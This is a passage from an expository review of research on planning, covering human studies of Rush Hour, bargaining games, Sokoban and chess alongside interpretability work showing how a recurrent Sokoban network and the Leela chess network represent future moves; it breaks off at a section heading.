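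Puzzle difficulty provides a separate kind of evidence. If people work through subgoals, puzzles with many interdependent subgoals should be harder for them. Ragni and colleagues tested this with 20 people and 21 puzzles from the junior edition of Rush Hour. They drew a graph of which cars block which, starting from the red car, and gave each puzzle a score that rises with the number of subgoals. Each loop in the graph also raises the score, and loops that begin deeper raise it more.

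They report scores for six of the puzzles. The two easy ones had scores of 3 and 5, and at least 85% of people solved each in the fewest possible moves. The two moderate ones had scores of 22 and 16, and people who solved them used about four to six more moves than necessary. The two hard ones had scores of 48 and 30. People used about eleven extra moves on these, and 10% failed to solve one while 20% failed to solve the other.

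The score separates the three levels of difficulty well but is less reliable within them. Of the two moderate puzzles, nobody solved the one with the lower score in the fewest moves, whereas 20% did so for the other. Puzzles with more subgoals tend to need more moves, which would also make them harder for a forward planner.

### Games in which people start from the beginning

If people generally reasoned backward when it was the better method, they should do so in short games where it guarantees the best result. Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues tested this in *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind* (2012), using a game called Marble Drop. A white marble rolls past three sets of trapdoors towards four bins, A to D, each holding one blue and one orange marble. At the first set, the participant can drop the white marble into bin A or send it on. At the second, a computer opponent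 can drop it into B or send it on. At the third, the participant chooses between C and D. Each player wants the white marble to land in the bin with the darkest marble of their own colour.

A player who reasons backward starts with the final choice. They work out whether they would prefer C or D, then whether the opponent would prefer B to that bin, and then whether they themselves would prefer A to the result. This takes three comparisons, and the player needs to remember only one outcome at a time. A player who reasons forward starts at A and looks along the bins for something better. If they find it, they must check whether the opponent would let them reach it, and go back if not. Meijering and colleagues call this forward reasoning plus backtracking. It also leads to the right answer, but the player has more to remember.

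A camera tracked the eyes of 23 students as they played games that required them to consider all three decisions. The experimenters listed the order in which a player using each method would look at the marbles, then counted how many looks they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the actual order into the predicted one. The actual orders were closer to those predicted by forward reasoning plus backtracking. Left-to-right runs of looks were most common in the first two seconds, while right-to-left runs were spread over about five seconds. The students still chose correctly about 90% of the time. Some had to predict the opponent's choice before making their own, but this made no reliable difference to where they looked.

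One objection is that the students may have first looked over the marbles from left to right and only then reasoned backward. Meijering and colleagues reply that people also kept looking at the trapdoors, even though these were the same in every game. This suggests that the students were thinking about the decisions as they looked, but it doesn't establish in which direction they were reasoning. The predicted orders for backtracking contain the same comparisons as those for backward reasoning, so a quick scan followed by backward reasoning would look very similar to forward reasoning plus backtracking. The backtracking orders are also longer than those for backward reasoning alone, which probably helped them match the students' long records of looks. The experiment shows fairly clearly that people don't begin by looking at the end of the game, but it is less clear that they reason forward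 once they have seen all the marbles.

Bargaining experiments avoid part of this problem by hiding the information until people ask for it. Two players divide a pot of money. One makes an offer, and if the other refuses, the pot shrinks and they swap roles, up to a fixed number of rounds. A player who reasons backward works back from the last round to find the smallest offer that the other player should accept in the first. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) ran three-round games on a computer that recorded which amounts people looked up. An equal split would have been $2.50 and backward reasoning led to an offer of $1.25, but people offered $2.11 on average.

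Generosity could explain that offer, so some people played against robots that they knew would reason backward. According to *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, they offered the robots $1.84, which is lower but still well above $1.25. After instruction in backward reasoning, they offered $1.22. Without instruction, people looked at the later amounts too briefly, and in the wrong order, for backward reasoning. They could evidently reason backward, since they learned it quickly, but most did not think to do it.

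In *Backward Induction or Forward Reasoning?*, Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser (2012) studied when people stop reasoning backward. Their 248 participants played games of up to two, three, four and five rounds, in that order, and paid a small fee for information about later rounds. About a third offered an equal split however long the game was. Most of the others seemed to reason backward in the two-round game but look only at the next round when there could be three. However, a player in the two-round game who looks only at the next round can use the same information to arrive at the same offer of 36 out of 100. These players may therefore have looked only at the next round in both games, a method that happens to give the right answer in the shorter one.

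### What favours each direction

In *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction*, Sharp and Eldar (2024) varied the structure of a task to see whether people would switch between predicting forward and backward. They call an environment diverging if there are more possible future events than present ones, and converging if there are fewer. Working backward requires fewer predictions in a diverging environment, and working forward requires fewer in a converging one. Their plain-language account, *Why people predict backward or forward*, compares this to a paper maze with many dead ends and a single route to the exit. Someone who starts from the exit avoids the dead ends they would run into from the entrance.

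In the experiments, people first learned which emojis tended to lead to which others. They then had to choose the action most likely to lead to an emoji that earned a large reward. Predicting forward and predicting backward give different answers if some starting emojis appeared more often than others during learning. Suppose a person saw a tree 80 times and it led to the reward 40 times, while a shoe appeared 20 times and led to it 15 times. The shoe is the better choice because it leads to the reward three-quarters of the time, and the tree only half. But a person who thinks back from the reward to what usually came before it will remember the tree. Sharp and Eldar used this error to infer from people's choices whether they were predicting forward or backward. Across six experiments with 1,299 people, participants predicted backward in diverging environments and forward in converging ones,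 including in tasks that required two actions.

Rush Hour resembles the diverging case, since most of the available moves lead nowhere useful. It also specifies the goal in advance and shows every obstacle on the board. In Marble Drop, players don't know which bin to aim for until they have worked out what the opponent will do. Each decision has only two options, and the board shows the decisions from left to right in the order they happen. Meijering and colleagues think this layout and the habit of thinking from causes to effects both encourage forward reasoning. They also suggest that backward reasoning requires a deep understanding of how a task is structured, and the effect of instruction in the bargaining games fits that idea.

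Some of these explanations have stronger support than others. When Sharp and Eldar reversed the structure of their task, people reversed the direction in which they made predictions. Nobody did the same for the layout of Marble Drop, for example by showing the last decision first. People in the emoji experiments predicted one event from another, which does not require breaking a goal into subgoals. These experiments support the idea that people choose a direction to suit the task, but they do not test the AND-OR tree.

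### Choosing a subgoal and keeping it in mind

The γ model assumes that people choose among actions and obstacles at random. In the example with Car 1, it therefore assigns a probability of about 27% to moving Car 2 or Car 3 to the left, although almost anyone can see that moving Car 1 down is easier. Olieslagers and colleagues expect that people use heuristics, such as preferring the subgoal that looks easiest or the move that shifts a car the fewest squares. They left these out because the possible heuristics are endless, and the few additional parameters they tried did not improve the predictions enough to justify keeping them.

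The model also has no separate term for memory; γ stands in for memory, attention and motivation together. Because γ depends only on the number of subgoals along a branch, it is the same for an action with one obstacle as for an action with three. But a real player facing three obstacles would have to remember the other two while dealing with the first. Kuperwajs and colleagues list how best to search a tree with limited memory as an open question in the field.

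In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied memory limits directly in Minesweeper, where numbers on a grid show how many mines are in the neighbouring squares. In their first experiment, people judged whether squares contained mines, one at a time, in an order the experimenters chose. People who could see the squares they had already solved stayed as accurate or improved as the game went on, while those who could not became less accurate than the first group. A helpful order also made people more accurate at the start. The Rush Hour board always shows where the cars are, but not which subgoal the player is working on.

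In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order but could see only a three-by-three window, which they moved with the mouse. Cheyette and colleagues fitted a model that keeps a list of the possible arrangements of mines in a small part of the board. If the list outgrows the model's memory, some possibilities are lost at random, which can lead to a false conclusion. Before processing another number on the grid, the model compares the expected information gain with how much would be lost from memory and how long the step would take. If the loss and time are too great, it switches to another problem. Unlike the γ model, this model has an explicit rule for choosing what to process next.

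The fitted memory capacity was 13.8 bits. By the model's measure, that is just enough to remember which of the 16 arrangements of mines in four squares are still possible. Removing the memory limit worsened the model's predictions about three times as much as removing the simulated player's ability to anticipate forgetting, and about thirteen times as much as removing the time penalty. Minesweeper players deduce where the mines are rather than plan a sequence of moves towards a goal, so these figures don't carry over to Rush Hour. But they show that a memory limit predicts behaviour that a time penalty alone does not.

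The γ model also discards its tree after every move and builds a new one. Olieslagers and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a player who has worked out a chain of subgoals probably makes several moves before thinking again. They propose using response times and eye movements to find out when players begin a new train of thought.

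## Sokoban: a network that plans from both ends

Every move in Rush Hour is reversible, so a player who follows a bad plan loses only time. In Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle from around 1980, one bad move can make a level impossible to solve. The player controls a warehouse keeper in a small maze and has to get every box onto a target square. The keeper can push one box at a time by walking into it, but can never pull. To push a box to the right, the keeper must stand just to its left. A box in a corner is stuck for good, because walls fill the squares the keeper would need to push from. A box against a long straight wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, and a box in a corridor may cut the keeper off from the other boxes. The player may make several more pushes before noticing the mistake.

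Players therefore do better if they plan before the first push. Researchers now know more about how one small network plans in Sokoban than about how people plan in it.

### What makes a level hard for people

Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, put 35 levels on a website and recorded every move and how long the player took before making it. Each level had four boxes, and the mazes were similar in size. 294 volunteers solved at least one level, and the data contain 2,071 solutions and 785 hours of play. The median solving time ranged from about one minute for the easiest level to almost an hour for the hardest.

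A position is dead if no sequence of moves from it can solve the level. About 74% of the positions in these levels were dead, but people spent only 14.5% of their time in them. They may have seen dead positions in advance and avoided them, or entered them and quickly restarted. The share of time is consistent with both explanations, but people made 21,511 attempts to produce those 2,071 solutions, so they must often have given up or started again.

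People spent most of their time far from the solution. Once they were halfway there, they usually finished quickly. A longer technical report on the same data, *Human Problem Solving: Sokoban Case Study* (2010), maps the positions of difficult levels and finds that many have a bottleneck, a narrow set of positions between the start and the solution. People spent most of their time before reaching it. The average level had only 3,697 positions, of which 823 could still lead to a solution. A simple program can search that many almost instantly, so the number of positions doesn't explain why people find these levels hard.

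The difficulty ratings confirm this. The number of positions had a rank correlation of only −0.07 with the median solving time. The length of the shortest solution had a correlation of 0.47, much lower than the 0.90 that *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?* (Jarušek and Pelánek, 2011) reports for Rush Hour. The best predictor for Sokoban was how easily a level splits into two smaller problems. To measure this, Jarušek and Pelánek divided the four boxes into two pairs, in each of the three possible ways, and counted any run of pushes within one pair as a single step. The fewest steps needed to solve a level had a rank correlation of 0.82 with solving time. One level needed only two steps, because the player could deal with one pair of boxes and then the other, and its median time was about three minutes. Another level needed at least seven steps, and its median time was almost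 54 minutes. The exact ranking of the predictors is uncertain, because there were only 35 levels and some correlations were close. Treating each box separately, for example, gave 0.74.

Jarušek and Pelánek also wrote a simple model of how people move through a level. If the current position is d moves from the solution, a move that brings the player closer scores d + 25, and any other move scores d, except that moves into dead positions score zero. Each move's probability is proportional to its score. Suppose there are four safe moves and only one brings the player closer. The probability of that move is 75/225, or one-third, at a distance of 50, and 30/45, or two-thirds, at a distance of five. The simulated player therefore wanders at first and moves more directly near the end, as people do. But the model uses the true distance to the solution, which no solver knows, so it describes where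 people go without explaining how they choose their moves.

### A network with no search built in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan in Sokoban without a search procedure or a model of the rules. They called their design DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Each layer stores a stack of number grids, called channels, with the same layout as the board. To update the number for one square, the layer combines the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. The channels keep their contents from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began earlier.

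The version called DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them all three times, in passes called ticks, before each move. It therefore performs nine layers of computation in sequence for every step the keeper takes. Guez and colleagues trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one and a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A network with imagined rollouts built into its design solved 84%.

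Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar problems, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. To test whether more time helped, they made the keeper stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network continued to run. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved by about 5%. The extra steps did not help a simpler recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board.

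Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, investigated why the extra steps helped. They trained their own DRC(3,3) network and found that six thinking steps raised its solve rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with these thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. This earned an immediate reward but could block the way for the other boxes. The thinking steps delayed the first push until the network had worked out more of the solution. They helped most in levels with long solutions.

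This doesn't prove that the network plans. A collection of learned rules of thumb might also work better with more ticks, because information needs time to spread across the board. Researchers had to look inside the network to settle the question.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a DRC(3,3) network would store its plan square by square. They trained one kind of probe to predict whether the keeper would later step onto a given square, and from which direction, and another to predict whether the keeper would push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square.

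These probes were far more accurate than similar ones trained on the board itself. Adding neighbouring squares to the input helped the board probes considerably but the network probes hardly at all. The network had therefore already combined information from different parts of the board and stored the result for each square at that square's position.

When Bush and colleagues drew the readings as arrows on the board, most of the arrows joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed from tick to tick. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor, the shortest way to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the keeper off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In another level, the network planned to push two boxes to the same target, although one of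 them could reach only that target. It then sent the other box elsewhere.

These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues chose them by eye from levels they had designed to make the plans easy to see. Their interventions are stronger evidence. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity so that the probes would decode the long route. In the third layer, this made the keeper walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of the same size. The box interventions were less reliable in the first layer, where they succeeded in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

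Bush and colleagues also tested the network at intervals during its early training. The better the probes could read a plan, the more the network benefited from extra thinking steps. We would expect this if the network uses the extra time to improve the plan that the probes read.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested similar probes on the hardest standard levels, where a player who pushes each box to the nearest target will usually fail. Their probe could read more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, while the median solution in the network's training levels was only 30 steps long. The plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps, so an overseer who read it at the start could see routes that the network would soon abandon.

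Changing the plan in these levels was harder. When Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues altered the planned direction of a box at its current square, the box went the new way in 49.3% of cases on average. The change often failed when it would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The same method redirected the keeper's path in only 20.7% of cases. Bush and colleagues redirected the keeper much more successfully, but their levels offered two clear routes, and they both blocked the short one along its length and pointed to the long one.

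Together, the experiments show that the network plans by the standard of causal intervention, because its choices depend on stored predictions about later moves, particularly the routes of the boxes.

### Path channels

A probe combines many numbers, some of which may be correlated with the plan without being part of it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead examined all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 experiments, 32 in each of three layers. Many had a simple meaning. In a "box-down" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that when a box is there, the keeper will push it down.

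Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues identified 59 path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for keeper movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the keeper, and eight pick out the next move. They could not find a clear meaning for the remaining 21.

Some path channels hold moves for the next ten or so steps, while others hold moves for later. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, then passes it to a short-term channel.

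To test whether these channels carry the plan, the researchers erased the channels' memory of the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference could have come from erasing more channels, so the researchers also erased the memory of random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the memory needed for these levels is therefore in the path channels, though the others contribute something.

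They also edited the box and keeper channels in 10,000 positions to make the keeper take a different action, which worked 88.1% of the time. Editing only the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier probe. Editing only the keeper channels worked 53.2% of the time, partly because these channels have no effect while the keeper is pushing a box.

### How a plan forms on one small level

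Because the path channels have clear meanings, researchers can examine the weights that connect them to see how one part of a plan produces the next. In an open level where the only box is above and to the left of its target, the keeper can push it down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally long.

In the first ticks, the network starts route fragments at both the box and the target. The box-down and box-right channels both become active at the box's square. Near the target, the box-down channel becomes active on the square directly above it and the box-right channel on the square directly to its left, because a box on either square would reach the target by moving in that direction.

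The network then extends these fragments forward and backward. In forward extension, if the network plans to push the box down from one square, the box will next be on the square below, so the weights spread the box-down activity to that square too. Backward extension starts from the target. If a box just above the target should move down, so should a box one square higher, so the weights spread the activity up to that square. Other weights let a route turn a corner by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These weights are weaker, so the network tends to extend a route in a straight line until something gets in the way.

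Each application of the weights extends a fragment by about one square. The layers and ticks allow several extensions before the keeper takes a step, and fragments all over the board grow at once. To stop a fragment from continuing past the target or into a wall, the network adds negative numbers to the path channels at those places.

Soon the fragments from the box meet those from the target, forming two complete routes for the same box. At each square, every short-term direction channel strengthens itself and weakens the others. The box-down channel strengthens itself slightly more than the box-right channel, so it becomes stronger at the box's square and the other route fades. By the end of the second step, the network has settled on pushing the box down first. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues removed the weights through which these channels weaken each other, both routes remained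 active.

This level has no dead ends, but a larger one shows how the network retreats from them. There, the route growing backward from the target passed the correct turning, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative number at the second wall spread back along the route and weakened it. The correct turning could then become active, and the new route soon met the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the second wall positive, the network planned to push the box through that wall.

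They repeated this test on similar cases from 512 levels. Reversing the negative number stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. Short-term channels also use negative numbers to select among competing directions, which may explain the lower figure.

The network usually finds short routes, but it does not seem to measure their length. In one experiment, researchers gave it two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each missing its last two squares. It completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. It apparently favours the route that connects first, which in an ordinary level is usually the shortest. Its training penalised every extra step, so this preference generally agrees with its reward but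 is not the same. An overseer who wrongly assumed that the network compared lengths would still predict its choices correctly most of the time.

### Whether this counts as search

Bush and colleagues describe the network's method as resembling a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They did not find that the network held several plans at once or represented each plan's value as a number.

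The path channels answer part of this objection, since two routes can exist at once and compete. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest that the strength of a route's activity works somewhat like an estimate of its value, with targets raising it and obstacles lowering it. But the competition is between directions at individual squares, and nobody has found a step where the network scores and compares complete solutions. Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly the term is defined, but either way there is good evidence that the network considers where its moves would lead.

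### Walking in circles to gain time

Someone watching the game sees none of these routes. They may see the keeper walk in a loop without touching a box. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels. They argue that most of them serve a purpose, although they look pointless because they change nothing and every step reduces the network's reward. The network must choose one of four directions at every step and cannot wait, so walking in a loop gives it more ticks to work on its plan without risking an irreversible push.

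Several findings support this explanation. Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete. Plans at the start of a cycle scored 51% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 68% for plans at the same stage of other levels. The lower-scoring plans then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60.

Those comparisons could reflect some other difference between the levels, but the researchers also intervened. When they gave the network six thinking steps before its first move, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the keeper made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new versions of the network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty,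 the more often these versions stood still instead of walking in cycles. A few cycles may still be accidents, but most seem to give the network time to plan.

An onlooker could easily mistake this for aimlessness, since the keeper also walks in cycles after a level has become impossible to solve, until time runs out. The same behaviour can therefore mean that the network is improving its plan or that no plan can succeed. To tell which, the onlooker would have to work out whether the level is still solvable, or read the plan from the network's activity. People may use timing as a clue when they watch someone play, and *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) tests this with Sokoban levels. But a keeper that walks in a loop gives the onlooker no visible pause to interpret.

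### Compared with human backward reasoning

Like people who solve Rush Hour, the Sokoban network uses the goal to narrow the moves it considers. The AND-OR tree model of Rush Hour follows one chain of obstacles at a time, whereas the network extends routes for several boxes across the whole board at once. The network also works both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

A subgoal in Rush Hour comes with a reason, whereas the network's path channels show where each box will go but not why. When the network in Bush and colleagues' example switched a box to a different target, the new arrows did not show that the first target was needed for another box. An overseer could see the change but would have to study the board to understand it.

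The arrows also give little information about the order in which the keeper will move the boxes. The long-term and short-term channels only roughly separate later moves from earlier ones. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues could not explain what determines when it switches. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to follow the plan, because people find levels hardest when they require many switches between groups of boxes.

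The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about the network. Jarušek and Pelánek recorded moves and times but not where people looked or what they said, so their data do not show whether people plan backward in Sokoban. They also thought that means-ends analysis applied to Sokoban only in a very limited sense. Their levels had four boxes, like the levels on which Guez and colleagues trained the network, so they could support a more direct comparison. If the network needed more thinking steps in levels with more switches, its difficulties would at least resemble people's.

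### One small network, partly explained

DRC(3,3) is tiny by current standards, with about 1.29 million adjustable weights. Its design suits Sokoban because its memory has the same layout as the board and its weights connect neighbouring squares, which makes it easy to extend a route one square at a time. A network that stores the board differently might learn another method.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analysed one trained network in detail, then checked four more with the same design but different random starting points. They labelled the channels automatically and found short-term and long-term path channels in all four networks, along with weights that extend routes in both directions. Most of the four also showed the expected competition between directions. The planning method is therefore not an accident of one training run, but these checks cannot show whether networks with other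 designs would learn it.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in DRC networks with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a different type of network that has no memory between moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports reading plans from four larger recurrent networks trained on Sokoban. In that study, a two-layer network started with a less complete plan than a four-layer one, but it caught up over the following steps and solved almost as many levels. This supports the idea that such networks can spread their planning over several moves. However, researchers have analysed only DRC(3,3)'s weights in this much detail.

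Even there, the account has gaps. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels and the switching between boxes, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report that some of the network's choices seem to depend on irrelevant details. Moving the keeper by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan that is no better. An overseer who has read the network's plan for one level therefore cannot safely assume that it will plan the same way in a nearly identical one.

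## Chess: what players report, where they look and what a network computes

The records of people playing Sokoban contain only moves and times. In chess, researchers have also asked players to think aloud since the 1930s, and have tracked some players' eye movements. Other researchers have searched the activity of a strong chess network for signs of moves it has not yet made. Chess therefore allows a closer comparison than Sokoban does between what a person can tell an observer and what a network's activity contains.

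### De Groot's think-aloud study

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978, first published in Dutch in 1946), De Groot analysed records of chess players thinking aloud, which he had collected between 1938 and 1943. The players included grandmasters and two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. He ran some of the sessions on a ship taking players to a tournament in Buenos Aires. Each player saw an unfamiliar position from a real game and had to choose a move as if playing in a tournament. De Groot asked them to say everything that came into their heads, including ideas that might turn out to be wrong. He sat opposite and interrupted only if a player fell silent for unusually long.

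A trial ended when the player made a move on the board. Players often announced that they would play a certain move and then went on thinking without playing it, so de Groot did not count such remarks as decisions. A listener who believed these announcements would sometimes have predicted the wrong move.

In the records, de Groot found a habit of progressive deepening, in which a player examines a move briefly, turns to another, then comes back to the first and follows it further. In the position de Groot used most often, a player might notice that a white bishop can take a knight and that Black has to retake with a pawn. After considering a different plan, the player might return to the capture and work out where the white queen should go next. De Groot compared this to scientific research, in which people test the same proposals more and more thoroughly before weighing them against each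 other.

De Groot had expected masters to choose better moves than weaker players and to calculate further ahead. They chose better moves but did not calculate further. De Groot called a similar summary of the result "somewhat overstated", and the position with the bishop shows one reason for caution. Capturing the knight is the best move, but it gives up a strong attacking bishop. The grandmasters looked a few moves ahead, saw that White would have the better game, and chose the capture without working out the forced win that follows. Many of the weaker players never mentioned the capture. Their difficulty was in thinking of the move, so the masters had little reason to look further ahead in this position. A position that required a long calculation might have shown a difference in how far the two groups calculate.

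The method could also have hidden some of the masters' lookahead. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that a person who recognises something at once cannot report the steps that led to it. A master who saw immediately how a line would end might name only its first move. De Groot's finding therefore applies only to the lines that players put into words. It also doesn't settle whether experts in general look further ahead than weaker players, as stronger players of four-in-a-row seem to.

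### Learned patterns

Masters may find better moves because they start with better candidates, rather than because they search further. To look for the source of this advantage, De Groot showed four players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. Over 14 positions, a grandmaster and a master each earned 93% of the available points. A strong player below master level earned 68%, and a weaker player earned 51%.

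The master sometimes remembered what the pieces could do better than where they stood. In one trial, de Groot had mistakenly set up a pawn where a black bishop should have been. The master assumed that Black must have a bishop and tried to work out where it was. He knew which captures were possible, and he ruled out one square after another because he would have noticed a bishop attacking something or getting in the way there.

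Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, showing them each position for five seconds. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions and the master's advantage disappeared, so that advantage did not come simply from a better memory.

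Chase and Simon attributed the difference to chunks, groups of pieces that a player has learned to recognise as a unit. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be grouping them in fours or fives. Chase and Simon proposed that the same rapid recognition brings good moves to mind. If so, masters would search about as many possibilities as weaker players but waste less time on bad ones.

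This experiment tested memory for positions, so applying its result to how players choose moves is an inference. It also had only one player at each level. The inference does fit de Groot's weaker players, who never thought of the winning capture. Chase and Simon also thought this recognition happens too quickly for a player to describe accurately, so masters can probably name the move that came to mind but not what suggested it.

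### A search that players misdescribed

A familiar pattern can also keep a player from finding a better move, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) describe an eye-tracking experiment they first reported in 2008 in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. They asked players to find White's shortest win in a position with two forced checkmates. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that all good players know, in which White sacrifices the queen to make a black rook block its own king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Both began with the same queen check.

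The players were Candidate Masters, whose ratings are about three standard deviations above the average chess player's. One group saw the position with both solutions. The other saw almost the same position, but with a black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate. Nobody in the first group found the three-move mate, and everybody in the second group did.

To find out why, the experimenters identified three squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and four that mattered only for the shorter mate. They measured how much time players spent looking at each set during the first ten seconds, the last five seconds and four equal periods in between. Players in the first group quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. But their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate, and they spent little time on those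 needed for the shorter mate. The second group at first looked about equally at both sets, then concentrated on the squares of the shorter mate just before announcing it.

A companion study, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, measured the size of the effect by comparing players of different strengths. The results for this chess problem were as follows:

| Level | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate when both existed | Found it when the familiar mate was impossible |
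|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar mate was available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, a drop of roughly three standard deviations. The effect continued after the familiar mate was removed. Players who had first worked on the two-solution position took 78 seconds to solve the position without that mate, while comparable players who had not took 37 seconds.

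The players had no reason to lie and were trying to find a shorter mate, but they were mistaken about how widely they were searching. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* adds that the players' descriptions of their thinking gave no insight into why they missed the shorter mate. This is compatible with Ericsson and Simon's defence of think-aloud protocols, which covers the thoughts a person is attending to. A player who says "I am looking for something shorter" states an aim but leaves out the moves under consideration. If the players had named each line as they examined it, a listener might have noticed that the same knight moves kept coming up. An overseer should therefore trust a list of the alternatives somebody considered more than an assurance that they looked for alternatives.

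Eye movements also need careful interpretation, since players do not always look at the square they are thinking about. The second group may also have looked at the key squares because they had already found the mate, rather than finding it by looking there. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, reduced the first problem by using positions where the best move was in a different part of the board from the familiar one. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while some experts gradually looked away and found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A familiar idea therefore seems to hold a player's attention most strongly when it is good enough to play.

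### A chess network without a search program

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the researchers examined the network alone. It processes a position once through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

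The network learned by imitating the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela. It may have learned shortcuts that give the same answers, or it may have learned to look ahead internally. The network is a transformer, like most language models, but it stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares rather than for each piece of text. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. Researchers can examine or change what the network stores at a particular square, which makes it easier to investigate whether it looks ahead.

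In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Each move by one player is a ply, so the knight move is the first ply and the checkmate is the third. If the network looks ahead, something it stores at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

### Changing the activity at a future square

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching, a causal intervention that swaps activity between two positions:

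1. They make a small change to the puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, so that the knight move is no longer good. They choose a change that a much weaker network hardly responds to, because such a change is more likely to matter only to a player who looks ahead.
2. They run Leela on the altered puzzle and save its activity.
3. They run Leela on the original puzzle, but at one layer they replace the activity at a single square, such as h4, with the saved activity for that square.
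4. They let the remaining layers run as usual and check how much less likely the network is to choose the knight move.

They measured the change in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Replacing the activity at the third-ply square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% would fall to 13%. Replacing the activity at the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The same move would then fall to about 37%.

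In early layers, the important square was the one where the two puzzles differed. The third-ply square became important in the middle layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the last layers. This pattern would be expected if the network computes something about the rook's later move and then uses it to choose the knight move.

The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that the first move remains good even if the network no longer identifies the best reply.

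### What the attention heads carry

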